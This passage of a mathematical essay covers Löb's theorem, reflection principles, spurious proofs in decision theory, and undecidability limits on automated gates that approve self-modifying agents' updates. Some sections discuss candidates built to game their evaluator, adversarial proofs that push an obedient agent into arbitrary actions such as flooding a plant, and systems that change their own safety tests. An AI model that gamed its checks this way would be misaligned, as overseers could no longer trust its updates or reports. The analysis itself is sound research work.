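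Turing also conjectured that repeatedly adding the soundness schema would eventually prove any true sentence of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, explain that Feferman refuted this in 1962 but proved it for a stronger schema, uniform reflection. Its axioms have the form "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". An axiom of this kind allowed a parent to conclude that the Goodstein code completes every task. Every true sentence of arithmetic, including those about usefulness that are not step-checkable, has a proof in some theory in some sequence built by repeatedly adding uniform reflection.

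Pakhomov and colleagues also work out how long the sequences have to be. If one may use any computable ordering that PA can verify to be an ordering, a sequence of length ω + 1 is enough for any true claim of the form "this code completes every task", but length ω is not enough for some of these claims.

### Why the agent cannot follow the right sequence

Feferman's proof also relies on unusual descriptions of theories. Pakhomov and colleagues write that we know such a description gives the axioms of a natural theory only if we know that a certain sentence is true. An agent that already knew the sentence was true would not need the sequence.

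The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains that a sequence is safe to follow if the axioms of T are true and the description belongs to a genuine ordinal, because every theory in the sequence is then true. But telling which descriptions belong to genuine ordinals is harder than the halting problem. Even a machine given the right answer to every halting question could not do it in all cases.

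The agent also cannot store one good description and use it for everything. A single description that led to proofs of all true "never halts" sentences would give a consistent theory that solved the halting problem, which is impossible. The agent could instead follow an endless path through longer and longer descriptions, and some such paths lead to every truth of arithmetic. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that none of the paths that do so can be defined even in the class Σ¹₁, which goes far beyond anything a program can compute. It adds that Feferman himself emphasised how little these results show about what we can come to know.

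The agent could follow a stricter rule and extend its sequence along an ordering only after proving, in a theory it already accepts, that the ordering is a genuine ordinal. Logicians call such a sequence autonomous. In *Progressions of theories*, one participant sees no use for the completeness theorems in a discussion of what we can know in mathematics, and another asks whether autonomous sequences would do better. Autonomous sequences give the agent a usable method, but a program can carry it out and list every theorem it yields. The first incompleteness theorem therefore applies to all those theorems taken together, as it does to the theorems produced by any mechanical rule for adding axioms.

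### What accepting a theory commits one to

An agent needs a justification for adding even one axiom. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) describes Feferman's justification, which is that no single theory captures all of a person's mathematical beliefs, and that stronger theories make explicit what was already implicit in accepting the first. Someone who accepts PA but refuses to accept that its theorems are true seems not to have accepted PA fully.

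Łełyk and Nicolai derive a version of this from two principles that look weak:

- **Invariance.** If a simple, verifiable procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof in another, then accepting the second theory commits one to everything that accepting the first does.
- **Reflection.** If a very weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then accepting that theory commits one to "for every n, φ(n)".

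For any formula φ, string p and number n, T proves the sentence "if p is a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)". If p is a proof of φ(n), then T proves φ(n) by that proof, and the sentence follows. If p is not a proof of φ(n), then T proves that it is not, and the sentence follows because its condition is false.

We can therefore add all these sentences to T as axioms without gaining any new theorems. By Invariance, the enlarged list carries the same commitments as T. By Reflection, this list commits anyone who accepts it to uniform reflection for φ, the general statement that for every p and n, if p is a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n). So anyone who accepts T and the two principles is committed to uniform reflection for T, although T does not prove it.

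Each principle adds little by itself. Invariance holds if one's commitments are just the theorems of T, and for a large class of theories, Reflection alone yields no new theorems in the original language. Adding uniform reflection once is enough to satisfy both principles. One could object that accepting T means only accepting each theorem when one has a proof of it. On this view, a person may accept φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each for its own reason, without being in a position to accept the general claim. This view is coherent, but it requires rejecting Reflection, even for a theory that includes every instance as an axiom.

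The argument also leaves open whether an agent should have accepted T in the first place. An agent that accepts PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent would be committed to a contradiction by the same principles. Mathematicians' understanding of numbers gives them reasons to accept PA, and these reasons also support its soundness. An agent that was simply given a list of axioms may have no such reasons.

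### Trust as a belief outside the logic

A post on an internet forum proposes a way to avoid adding an axiom. Any agent that acts on its proofs already relies on its logic L. The post treats this reliance as a belief, held outside L, about how the symbols of L correspond to the world. Because the belief is not a sentence of L, Löb's theorem does not prevent the agent from holding it. The agent can then trust any proof in L, no matter who found it.

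A reader replied that writing this belief down gives a larger logic L′, which consists of L and the statement that L is sound. L′ does not prove its own soundness. An agent with the belief could therefore trust agents that use only L, but not agents that also have the belief, including itself. The reader also pointed out that the logician Alfred Tarski had shown how a stronger logic can describe what the sentences of L mean, so the belief is not entirely outside formal logic.

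The author answered that both agents would accept only proofs in L, and that the belief matters only when they apply a finished proof to the world. A chess program, for example, doesn't contain the assumption that its rules are the correct ones. The reader then asked what the agent would do differently. The author had said that the belief doesn't change how the agent reasons, but the original agent reasoned that way and could not approve its own copy.

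The author treated whether the second agent acts well on its proofs as a separate problem. Without that part, the proposal covers an assistant that only proves theorems, but not a successor that makes decisions. The reader later admitted to having been too stubborn in insisting on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. Even so, the belief will affect what the agent does only if a designer writes a rule for using it.

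### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver supplies such a rule, which lets the machine act on "T proves A" wherever it may act on A. This is enough for the assistant's report and for a proof the machine knows exists but could never write out. The rule fails in two other cases.

In the first case, the machine may act if A(n) holds for every n, and it has proved that for every n, T proves A(n). The new permission does not cover this, because it requires a single proof in T of the general statement. No consistent T can always derive the general statement from the fact that each instance is provable. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof in T of 0 = 1". T proves that each A(n) has a proof in T. If n encodes no such proof, a calculation confirms this. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could derive from this that A(n) holds for every n, it would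 prove Con(T), which no consistent T can do.

In the second case, the machine has proved "A, or T proves A". Both possibilities seem to justify the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either one separately.

The machine also cannot ignore the words "T proves" wherever they occur. For example, PA proves the true sentence "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from this sentence leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false.

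Weaver instead calls a sentence assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. If A holds, his axioms let us infer that A is assertible. They also state, for example, that if every A(n) is assertible, then so is "for every n, A(n)". But they do not include the principle "if A is assertible, then A". Accepting that principle would mean accepting all justifications at once, including those that use the principle itself.

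Leaving it out prevents the usual paradox. Consider a sentence L that holds if and only if L is not assertible. Suppose L holds. Then L is assertible, by the first of these axioms, and also not assertible, by the definition of L. So L does not hold. If we could also infer L from "L is assertible", it would follow that L is not assertible. But then L would hold by definition, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, Weaver does not assume that every sentence either is or is not assertible.

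He then adds these axioms to T, along with one stating that each of the other axioms is assertible. The resulting theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, using an argument that goes through an arbitrary proof line by line. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but it does not prove the consistency statement itself, so it does not violate the second incompleteness theorem.

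Finally, Weaver changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. If the machine and its assistant both use the new theory, the assistant's report is now enough for the machine to act, because whatever the theory proves is assertible. If the theory proves each A(n), then each A(n) is assertible, and so is the general statement. If the machine has proved "A, or the theory proves A", then A is assertible either way.

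If T is sound, the new theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. It is not enough for T to be consistent. If T is PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the new theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence then becomes assertible too, and the machine may take any action, including opening valve 3. So even with Weaver's rule, the designer has to judge that T is sound before giving the machine this permission.

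Weaver considers the problem much harder when the successor acts for itself. One option is to limit the second agent to proving theorems. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. His other solution gives each agent in an infinite sequence a slightly different standard. The nth agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κₙ times over (it is assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on). Each κₙ is one greater than κₙ₊₁, and this extra layer lets each agent approve its successor.

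Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so these constants cannot all stand for ordinary numbers. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard one. Under his argument, every agent is also allowed to activate the next, so each could pass the task on and none would carry it out, as with the button that nobody presses.

### An agent that doubts its own knowledge

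Ahrenbach avoids Löb's theorem by weakening what an agent believes about its own beliefs. His agent never believes a contradiction, and it believes a sentence only if, as far as it can tell, it might know the sentence. It need not believe that it does know the sentence. He considers an agent overconfident if it takes all its beliefs to be knowledge. Such confidence would also imply that whenever the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it, and the proof of Löb's theorem needs a principle of this form.

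The logic still assumes that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes a problem with such assumptions, called the Knower Paradox. Let G be a sentence that is true if and only if the agent does not know G. If the agent knew G, G would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know G, and G is true. But this argument proves G, and the agent knows every theorem, so it knows G.

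The argument does not use the principle that Ahrenbach drops. His logic avoids the contradiction only if the agent cannot form the sentence G, a restriction he rejects for human-like agents. Weaver's system can include the corresponding sentence because it omits the inference from "assertible" to "true".

### Whether people can see what the agent cannot

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that Gödel's theorems show that human minds can do something no machine can. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes an argument of this kind, which starts with all the mathematical sentences a person accepts. If the person's mind works like a Turing machine, a program can list these sentences. The sentences and everything that follows from them form a theory T. The person can then construct the Gödel sentence G for T and see that it is true, even though T does not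 prove it. So the person accepts a sentence that is not in T, although T was defined to contain every sentence the person accepts.

*Alan Turing*, an article on Turing's life and thought, explains that Penrose takes people's ability to see the truth of such sentences as evidence of physical processes in the brain that no program can compute. It also reports widespread disagreement about whether people really have this ability.

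The main difficulty is that Gödel's argument shows only that if T is consistent, G is true. T proves this conditional too, so a machine that reasons in T can get as far as the person has. To go further, the person must know that T is consistent. Claiming to know this may be reasonable for PA, but here T contains everything the person accepts in mathematics, and people sometimes accept things that turn out to contradict each other.

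The person must also know that T is the right theory. Someone might believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" but be unable to list those beliefs, and so be unable to construct G. The argument also assumes that a person can come to know a Gödel sentence by working through its proof. A similar assumption about knowledge leads to a contradiction in the Knower Paradox.

Löb's theorem can also apply to people. Suppose that a program can determine which sentences a person believes, and that these beliefs are consistent with PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows that if the person believes that "1 + 1 = 3" does not follow in PA from their beliefs, then it does follow. This contradicts the assumption of consistency, since PA refutes "1 + 1 = 3". Under these assumptions, the person cannot even believe that their mathematical beliefs fail to imply that 1 + 1 = 3.

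## An agent that tries to prove what it will choose

An agent that knows its own program can also reason about its next decision, such as whether the sentence "I will rewrite myself" is true. If the agent follows a program and actually reaches a decision, T proves the outcome. The sentence is then decidable in T, even if the agent seems able to go either way.

### Every completed decision has a proof

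Suppose the plant's agent runs a deterministic program that eventually outputs either "keep" or "rewrite". As with any program that halts, the record of the run gives a proof in T of which word it outputs. If the agent relies on sensor readings or random numbers, the record must include them, and T proves that an agent with those inputs makes that choice. This holds however long or subtle the deliberation is.

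The choice can therefore be undecidable in T only if the deliberation never ends. One example is an agent that searches without limit for a proof in T that the rewrite with the flooding routine is safe, and rewrites itself if it finds one. It never finds one, so it never rewrites itself. T cannot prove this because, as before, a proof that the search fails would amount to a proof of Con(T). T also doesn't prove that the agent rewrites itself, because that would be a false halting claim. So for this agent, "I will rewrite myself" is false but undecidable in T.

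An agent whose search has a limit always decides, so T always proves what the agent chooses. But T may be unable to prove or disprove that the choice was good, because S, the sentence that the new code never floods the plant, remains undecidable in T.

S differs from the conditional "if the agent rewrites itself, the plant stays dry". If the agent keeps its old code, T proves that the agent does not rewrite itself. T then also proves the conditional, because a conditional with a false condition is true. For the same reason, T proves "if the agent rewrites itself, the plant floods". Once T proves the choice, it proves every conditional about the option the agent rejects, so an agent that uses such conditionals to choose can choose very badly.

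### Why the agent may not foresee its choice

Suppose the agent deliberates by checking every string of up to a million symbols. A record of this search is far longer than that, so the agent never checks it. The agent may still find a shorter proof of what it will choose. If its program's last line outputs "keep" whatever the search finds, T can prove in a few lines that the agent keeps its old code. Prediction becomes difficult when the choice depends on what the agent proves about that choice.

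An agent could search for a proof in T that it will rewrite itself, rewrite itself if it finds one, and otherwise keep its old code. T can verify from the program that if T proves "the agent rewrites itself", then the agent does. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that the agent rewrites itself. The agent finds this proof and rewrites itself without evaluating the new code. If the search has a limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies if the limit is large enough. If we swap "keep" and "rewrite" in the program, the same argument shows that the agent keeps its old code, again without evaluating the new code.

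*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) concludes that such a proof can make an obedient agent take an arbitrary action, whether an adversary presents the proof or the agent thinks of it. But a consistent T cannot prove both that an agent keeps its code and that the same agent rewrites itself, so the action depends on which proofs the agent looks for, or on which proof someone shows it first.

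### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that compares the results of its options seems more sensible than one that obeys predictions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, show how it can fail too. Their agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. In terms of the plant, suppose that keeping the old code earns 5 and adopting a harmless rewrite earns 10. Let A be the agent's choice and U its earnings:

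```
U:  if A = rewrite, the earnings are 10
    if A = keep, the earnings are 5

A:  check all strings of up to N symbols for proofs in T of
    "if A = keep, then U = x, and if A = rewrite, then U = y",
    where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x greater than y: keep
    otherwise: rewrite
```

The obvious values are x = 5 and y = 10, which give the agent no reason to keep its old code. Yet if N is large enough, it does keep it. Let P be the sentence "if A = keep, then U = 5, and if A = rewrite, then U = 0". The argument has five steps:

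1. Suppose T has a proof of P with at most N symbols.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it keeps its old code and earns 5.
3. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not rewrite itself.
4. So if T has such a proof of P, then P is true. This reasoning uses only the two programs, so T can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves P. The agent finds the proof and settles for 5.

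P is true, so T has not proved anything false. The agent keeps its old code because it has proved P, and keeping the old code makes P true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They point out that more thought does not correct the error, and that the agent makes it only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

People can make similarly strange predictions. Someone who knows that she will take the ten dollars may think that she would have to be blind to take the five. The formal agent's absurd prediction is about the better option, but hers is about the worse one and, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, therefore does her no damage.

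*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an internet forum post, suggests that the argument may conflate "T proves P" with "this particular search finds a proof of P". For the program above, the two are equivalent up to the search limit, because the agent checks every string and reacts to any proof with x greater than y. The objection is stronger against an agent that acts on the first proof it finds of any such sentence. That agent might act on another proof before it reached a proof of P, so step 2 would fail. If it checks short proofs first, it will probably derive the values 5 and 10 directly from the program for U and adopt the rewrite.

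However, short proofs are not always the natural ones. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012) imagines adding a long calculation to the branch of U that leads to 10. The natural proof must include this calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof doesn't depend on that branch, so its length stays about the same. The seemingly harmless choice to consider short proofs first could then lead the agent to the worse option.

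The post's main example is an agent that accepts proofs from a separate program. That program considers only proofs that the option worth 5 is best, although the other option is worth 10. By Löb's theorem, a valid proof of this kind exists. The agent checks it, finds no mistake, and takes the 5. The untrusted suggester described earlier could not cause this harm if its proofs compared the results of two actions in a fixed model of the world that takes the action as an input. In Slepnev's example, the proof is about the program that will read it. Readers asked whether someone could also design U so that an ordinary search, which tries the shortest proofs first, would find a spurious proof first. One of them tried several constructions, but the discussion did not settle the question.

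### Is "if" the wrong word?

According to *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the trouble comes from using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if". This seems right, because the agent's refusal alone doesn't make it true that the agent would have earned 10 by adopting the rewrite.

The diagnosis does not give the agent another method, though. The agent has to work out what would follow from a choice that its own program may rule out, which would make the choice logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of "what if" reasoning do not cover impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to handle them, one using graphical models and one using proof search.

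One simple idea is to ignore a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its condition. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this by changing the formal system so that some proofs became longer than others. Whether the agent chose well would then depend on how proofs are written in T.

Uncertainty does not remove the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the same argument to the case in which it does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in agents that assign probabilities to logical sentences.

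### Taking any option that a proof rules out

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents a fix based on an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best in advance.) Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take a particular option. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.

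An agent with a consistent theory T never has to act on this rule. Suppose the agent found a proof in T, within its search limit, that it would not rewrite itself. It would then rewrite itself. Because this would be a completed decision, T would also prove that the agent rewrites itself, which would make T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof within the limit that rules out any option.

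This also keeps spurious proofs about rewriting out of the comparison that follows. T proves in a few lines, from the program for U, that if the agent rewrites itself it earns 10. Suppose T also had a short proof that if the agent rewrites itself it earns 0. The two proofs together would show that the agent does not rewrite itself. If the limit for the first search is comfortably more than twice the limit for the second, the first search would have found this combined proof. So the second search finds no such spurious proof, and the agent adopts the rewrite and earns 10.

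The record of the whole decision is still a proof in T that the agent does not keep its old code, but it is longer than the limit. The repair therefore depends on a limit that the designer has to choose, and Slepnev objects to such limits as a "magic constant" that one cannot derive from the problem description.

The rule also has a drawback if T is inconsistent. The agent may then find a proof ruling out some option and take it for that reason alone. For example, if opening valve 3 is one of its options, it may do so and flood the plant. The designer therefore has to trust T before installing the rule, as with Weaver's rule about assertible sentences.

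### An agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev avoids the limit by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts. No program can do this, but assuming such a device simplifies the logic. The agent can ask the oracle whether T has a proof, of any length, that the agent will not take a given option. If T is sound, the answer is always no, because if there were such a proof, the agent would take the option and make the theorem false.

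"I will rewrite myself" is therefore undecidable in T, even though the agent reaches a decision. This doesn't conflict with the earlier argument about completed decisions, because the oracle's answer covers infinitely many possible proofs at once, and no finite calculation in T can reproduce it.

Without a search limit, a consistent theory can prove something false about what the agent will choose. Let T be PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and suppose the agent asks first about keeping its code and then about rewriting. T proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that it has a proof of "the agent does not keep its code". It therefore also proves that the agent will keep its code and so will not rewrite itself. But T is consistent, so it has no proof that the agent does not keep its code. The oracle answers no to the first question and yes to the second, and the agent rewrites itself,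 contrary to what T proved. With a search limit, the answers could have been checked by calculation within T, which would have ruled this out.

Slepnev tests his agent on Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box if it expects the agent to take only that box. T proves from the program describing the problem that taking only the second box earns $1,000,000 and taking both earns $1,000. The repair prevents T from proving any other values, so the agent takes only the second box.

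For a harder test, suppose that keeping the old flooding routine earns 5, while rewriting it earns 10 if the agent's theory is consistent and 0 if it is not. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a choice with these payoffs for an agent that reasons in PA and does not use the repair. The agent takes the uncertain option only if PA proves that it earns 10.

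If PA proved this, PA would also prove that the agent takes the option, and therefore that PA is consistent, which PA can prove only if it is inconsistent. So the agent settles for 5. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA also proves that if the agent took the uncertain option, PA would be inconsistent and the agent would earn 0. The post argues that this conditional does not describe what would have happened. PA is consistent, so the uncertain option would have earned 10.

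With the repair and a halting oracle, the result depends on the order of the agent's questions. Suppose it first asks whether T proves that it will not keep its old code. If T were inconsistent, T would prove this, and the agent would keep its code. T can therefore prove that if the agent rewrites itself, T is consistent. The agent concludes that rewriting earns 10, and it rewrites itself.

Now suppose the agent asks about rewriting first. If T were inconsistent, the agent would rewrite itself at once. Otherwise it would do so only after proving that rewriting earns 10, and such a proof would again yield a proof of Con(T). T therefore proves that rewriting earns 0, and the agent keeps its old code. The repair excludes proofs that the agent won't take an option, but it doesn't ensure that the agent gives each option its true value.

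### Predictions that the chooser can reject

Philosophers and scientists have drawn conclusions about human freedom from similar limits on self-prediction, as Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, did in his 1960 paper *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. Suppose an observer examines a woman's brain and predicts that she will choose tea. Her beliefs are part of her brain's state, so believing the prediction would change the state it was based on, and she might then choose coffee.

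The observer could allow for this and look for a prediction that will come true if she believes it, but that prediction might not come true if she rejects it. MacKay concluded that she is not unconditionally bound to accept any prediction of her choice, even if her brain is as mechanical as a clock. The choice is logically indeterminate for her until she makes it.

This is not undecidability in Gödel's sense, because an observer who keeps quiet can predict the choice correctly. Similarly, T has a proof of what the repaired agent will decide, but the agent cannot find that proof within its limit. The argument also assumes that her belief affects her choice. If she would choose tea whatever anyone told her, she would be right to believe the prediction and wrong to reject it.

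The argument also may not establish freedom. The obedient program described earlier meets MacKay's condition, since its choice depends on which prediction it accepts, but it is easy to manipulate. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point about predictors that announce their predictions. If a person would fulfil more than one possible announcement, the predictor can control what they do by choosing which one to make. The person may be able to prevent this by deciding beforehand how to respond to announcements.

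In his 2012 paper *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd instead used the theory of computation to argue that even a deterministic decision can be unpredictable to the one who makes it, and that this unpredictability gives us the impression of free will. No general method can predict the decisions of every decision-maker, because such a method would solve the halting problem. In general, simulating one's own deliberation also takes at least as long as deliberating.

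Lloyd's test consists of four questions about an agent: whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by step-by-step reasoning that a computer could carry out, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. An agent that honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will.

The halting problem contributes less to this than it may seem to, because it concerns all decision-makers at once. If a particular decision ends, its outcome can be proved, so the argument about time, not the halting problem, explains why the decision-maker may not know the outcome beforehand. Even that argument allows exceptions, since many choices are easy to predict without a full simulation. Most people know that they will not jump off the next bridge they cross, and they don't usually feel less free for knowing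 it. Lloyd's test is also explicitly about who will believe in their own free will, so passing it does not show that the belief is true.

### Does agency require undecidability?

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the stronger claim that genuine autonomy implies undecidable questions about a system's future behaviour. Azadi defines an autonomous system as one that has internal states that do not depend only on its current inputs, generates some of its actions from those states, and reads from and writes to its environment. Azadi argues that such a system can simulate any Turing machine if it can achieve arbitrary goals. No program can then predict, for every starting state, whether the system will ever reach a given condition.

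The argument depends largely on the condition about arbitrary goals. A thermostat with a timer has internal states, switches the heating on partly because of them, and affects the room it measures. It seems to satisfy the definition, but it cannot simulate every Turing machine. The proof uses a system whose rules are chosen to imitate a universal machine, so it shows that some autonomous systems can do this, but not that all of them can.

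The conclusion also concerns an infinite class of questions, one for each possible starting state. The theorem does not show that any individual choice is undecidable. Poonen's point about single questions implies that one agent's choice in one situation cannot be undecidable in this sense, and if the agent reaches a decision, T proves what it is.

Azadi also argues that undecidability implies computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can predict the system much faster than by running it. A counterexample is a machine that can simulate any other but waits 2ᵏ steps after its kth real step. No program can tell, for every input, whether this machine will halt, but one can work out its later states much faster than it reaches them, by skipping the waiting.

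The paper also states that artificial systems, however complex, cannot have genuine agency. This claim comes from another author and is not derived from the paper's own definition, which refers only to what a system computes and how it interacts with its surroundings.

### Self-modification and the liar paradox

The liar paradox concerns the sentence "this sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, calls a certain kind of self-modification "the Liar writ large". The paper is about systems that can change the tests by which they recognise their own features, and what makes such a system the same system after a change.

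Perrier represents updating and self-description as operations and compares the results of doing them in different orders. A system can describe itself and then apply the update to the description, or update itself and then describe itself again. If the update changes the tests the description relies on, the two results generally differ, which means that the operations do not commute.

This is a useful way to state a real difficulty, because a system that reports "my safety rules are unchanged" may have changed what it counts as a safety rule. But operations that do not commute are common and need not lead to a paradox. For example, doubling a number and then adding 1 gives a different result from adding 1 and then doubling.

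The parallel with the liar paradox is also weaker than the paper claims. In the paper's account of the liar, the contradiction appears only if two operations commute, whereas its main result about self-modification is that two operations fail to commute. Perrier connects the two cases by arguing that the changed tests no longer keep a description separate from what it describes, but the algebra does not prove this step. The examples are uncertain too, since the paper lists the Darwin Gödel Machine first among systems with a fixed benchmark and later among systems that can change their own tests.

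An agent that takes any option T proves it will not take resembles the liar sentence more closely. If T proved "the agent will not rewrite itself" within the search limit, the proof would make the agent rewrite itself. The liar sentence has no consistent truth value, but T can lack such a proof. The agent then compares its options and makes a definite choice.

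## An automatic gate that must accept or reject every update

So far, the question has been whether the agent's theory T can prove a particular sentence about one rewrite. An agent that keeps improving itself needs a procedure to accept or reject each proposed update. If this procedure is a program, it is limited by undecidable problems, which no single program answers correctly in every case, rather than by a single sentence that T can neither prove nor refute.

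### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can tell for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to "the code never opens valve 3", but not to a property of the program's text such as "the code has at most 100 lines", which one can check by counting.

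To see why, take any program x and any input w. We can write a controller that silently runs x on w and opens valve 3 if x halts. The controller is safe exactly when x never halts on w, so a program that could recognise every safe controller would solve the halting problem. The rewrite with the flooding routine is a controller of this type, in which x searches for a proof of 0 = 1. For other properties, the controller imitates a suitable program once x halts, instead of opening a valve.

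### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, a preprint by Brian Moser and four colleagues, applies this kind of argument to self-improving agents. A gate is a program that takes the agent's current code p and a candidate q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the update. It could be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a neural network that rates outputs). The score J(p) represents how good program p really is, and it may be impossible to compute. The candidate is an improvement if J(q) > J(p).

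An ideal gate would accept every improvement and nothing else. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, no such gate exists, even for a very simple score. This score, J(p), is 1 if the program p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, including when p runs forever.

Suppose there were an ideal gate, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. We can write a candidate q that contains the gate's code and can also reconstruct its own text. On input 0, q runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and contradicts the verdict:

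- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. In that case J(q) = 0, and the gate has accepted an update that is not an improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. In that case J(q) = 1, and the gate has rejected an improvement.

The gate always finishes, so q always outputs something, and the gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects. The proof that no program solves the halting problem uses the same argument.

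The candidate q computes the gate's verdict by running the gate's code, so the verdict is the same whether or not anyone installs q. If the gate rejects q, a person who overrules the gate and installs q therefore gets a better agent. The designer could also change the gate to accept q as an exception. The new gate would judge q correctly, because q still runs the old gate, but it would misjudge another candidate that runs the new one.

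The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and that ranks some program above another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that, for a fixed p, the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate, q, which they regard as the formal counterpart of an update that games its evaluator. This comparison fits only the case where the gate accepts q, because q is then a bad update. If the gate rejects q, then q is a good update that the gate should have accepted.

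### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

An agent may not need to judge every candidate if it can find a single good one. Moser and colleagues define a searcher as a program that receives p and the code of a second program, which lists candidates. The searcher must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise report that it found nothing. They prove that no searcher always succeeds (Theorem 2), using a list whose first candidate runs the searcher and contradicts its choice, and whose other entries are all copies of p.

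There is also a shorter argument. Suppose the list consists of one candidate q, repeated forever. The searcher must return q if q is an improvement and report nothing otherwise, which is what an ideal gate does. Theorem 1 therefore rules out a perfect searcher too.

Letting the gate flip coins does not help either. Suppose a gate always finishes, however the coins land, and gives the wrong verdict on any pair with probability at most 1/3. For each pair, it can then use only finitely many sequences of coin flips. An ordinary program could therefore act as an ideal gate by going through them all, calculating the exact probability that the coin-flipping gate accepts, and accepting if this is at least 1/2.

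Hiding the gate's code prevents whoever proposes updates from directly building a candidate that the gate misjudges. Such a candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough of the gate's decisions may learn to predict them. Adding memory doesn't solve the problem, because in each state of its memory the gate misjudges some candidate.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because it is not simply a program. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on information from outside the automated loop. But the theorems give no evidence that a person would judge every update correctly.

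### Accepting only proved improvements

A gate can avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A more useful gate accepts q only if q comes with a proof, in a fixed sound theory T, that J(q) > J(p). Checking a proof always ends, and because T is sound, the gate accepts only improvements. Moser and colleagues cite the Gödel machine as the standard design of this kind.

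Such a gate rejects infinitely many improvements. For example, suppose that the old code p searches for a proof in T of 0 = 1 and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the candidate q outputs 1 immediately. Since T is consistent, p never outputs anything, and q is an improvement. But T cannot prove this, because it would have to prove that the search fails, which amounts to proving Con(T). The gate therefore rejects q and keeps p.

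There are infinitely many such cases. If the gate missed only finitely many, a program could list all improvements by going through the proofs in T and adding the missing pairs. When q outputs 1 immediately, the pair (p, q) is on this list exactly if p never outputs 1 on input 0. We could then find out whether any given p ever outputs 1 on input 0 by running p while generating the list, but Rice's theorem rules this out.

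With this simple score, however, the designer can avoid the loss by having the gate require only a proof that J(q) = 1, regardless of J(p). If q is an improvement, the record of its run is such a proof. Since 1 is the highest possible score, accepting q never makes the agent worse. The gate would accept some updates that leave the score unchanged, but it would not have to reject any that raise it.

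This works because whenever a program outputs 1, T can prove that it does. This no longer works if a score of 1 means that the program never opens valve 3, because T cannot prove every true claim of that form. The gate would then reject infinitely many harmless updates, including some that save energy.

### Time limits and finite lists

The results so far assume no limit on how long a program may run. Suppose instead that the score Jₘ(p) is 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within m steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the list of candidates is finite and that there is a time limit for producing each one.

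A searcher can then simulate p and each candidate for m steps and return the first candidate that scores higher than p. With a thousand candidates and a limit of a billion steps each, this takes about a trillion steps. Moser and colleagues prove that this search always ends and finds a candidate with a higher measured score if the list contains one. The limits may depend on p and on the list, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

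A candidate that contradicts the verdict now fails. To compute the verdict, it has to run the searcher, which simulates the candidate for up to m steps. The candidate would have to complete a simulation of its own run before that run ended, so it can't finish within m steps. Its measured score is 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it.

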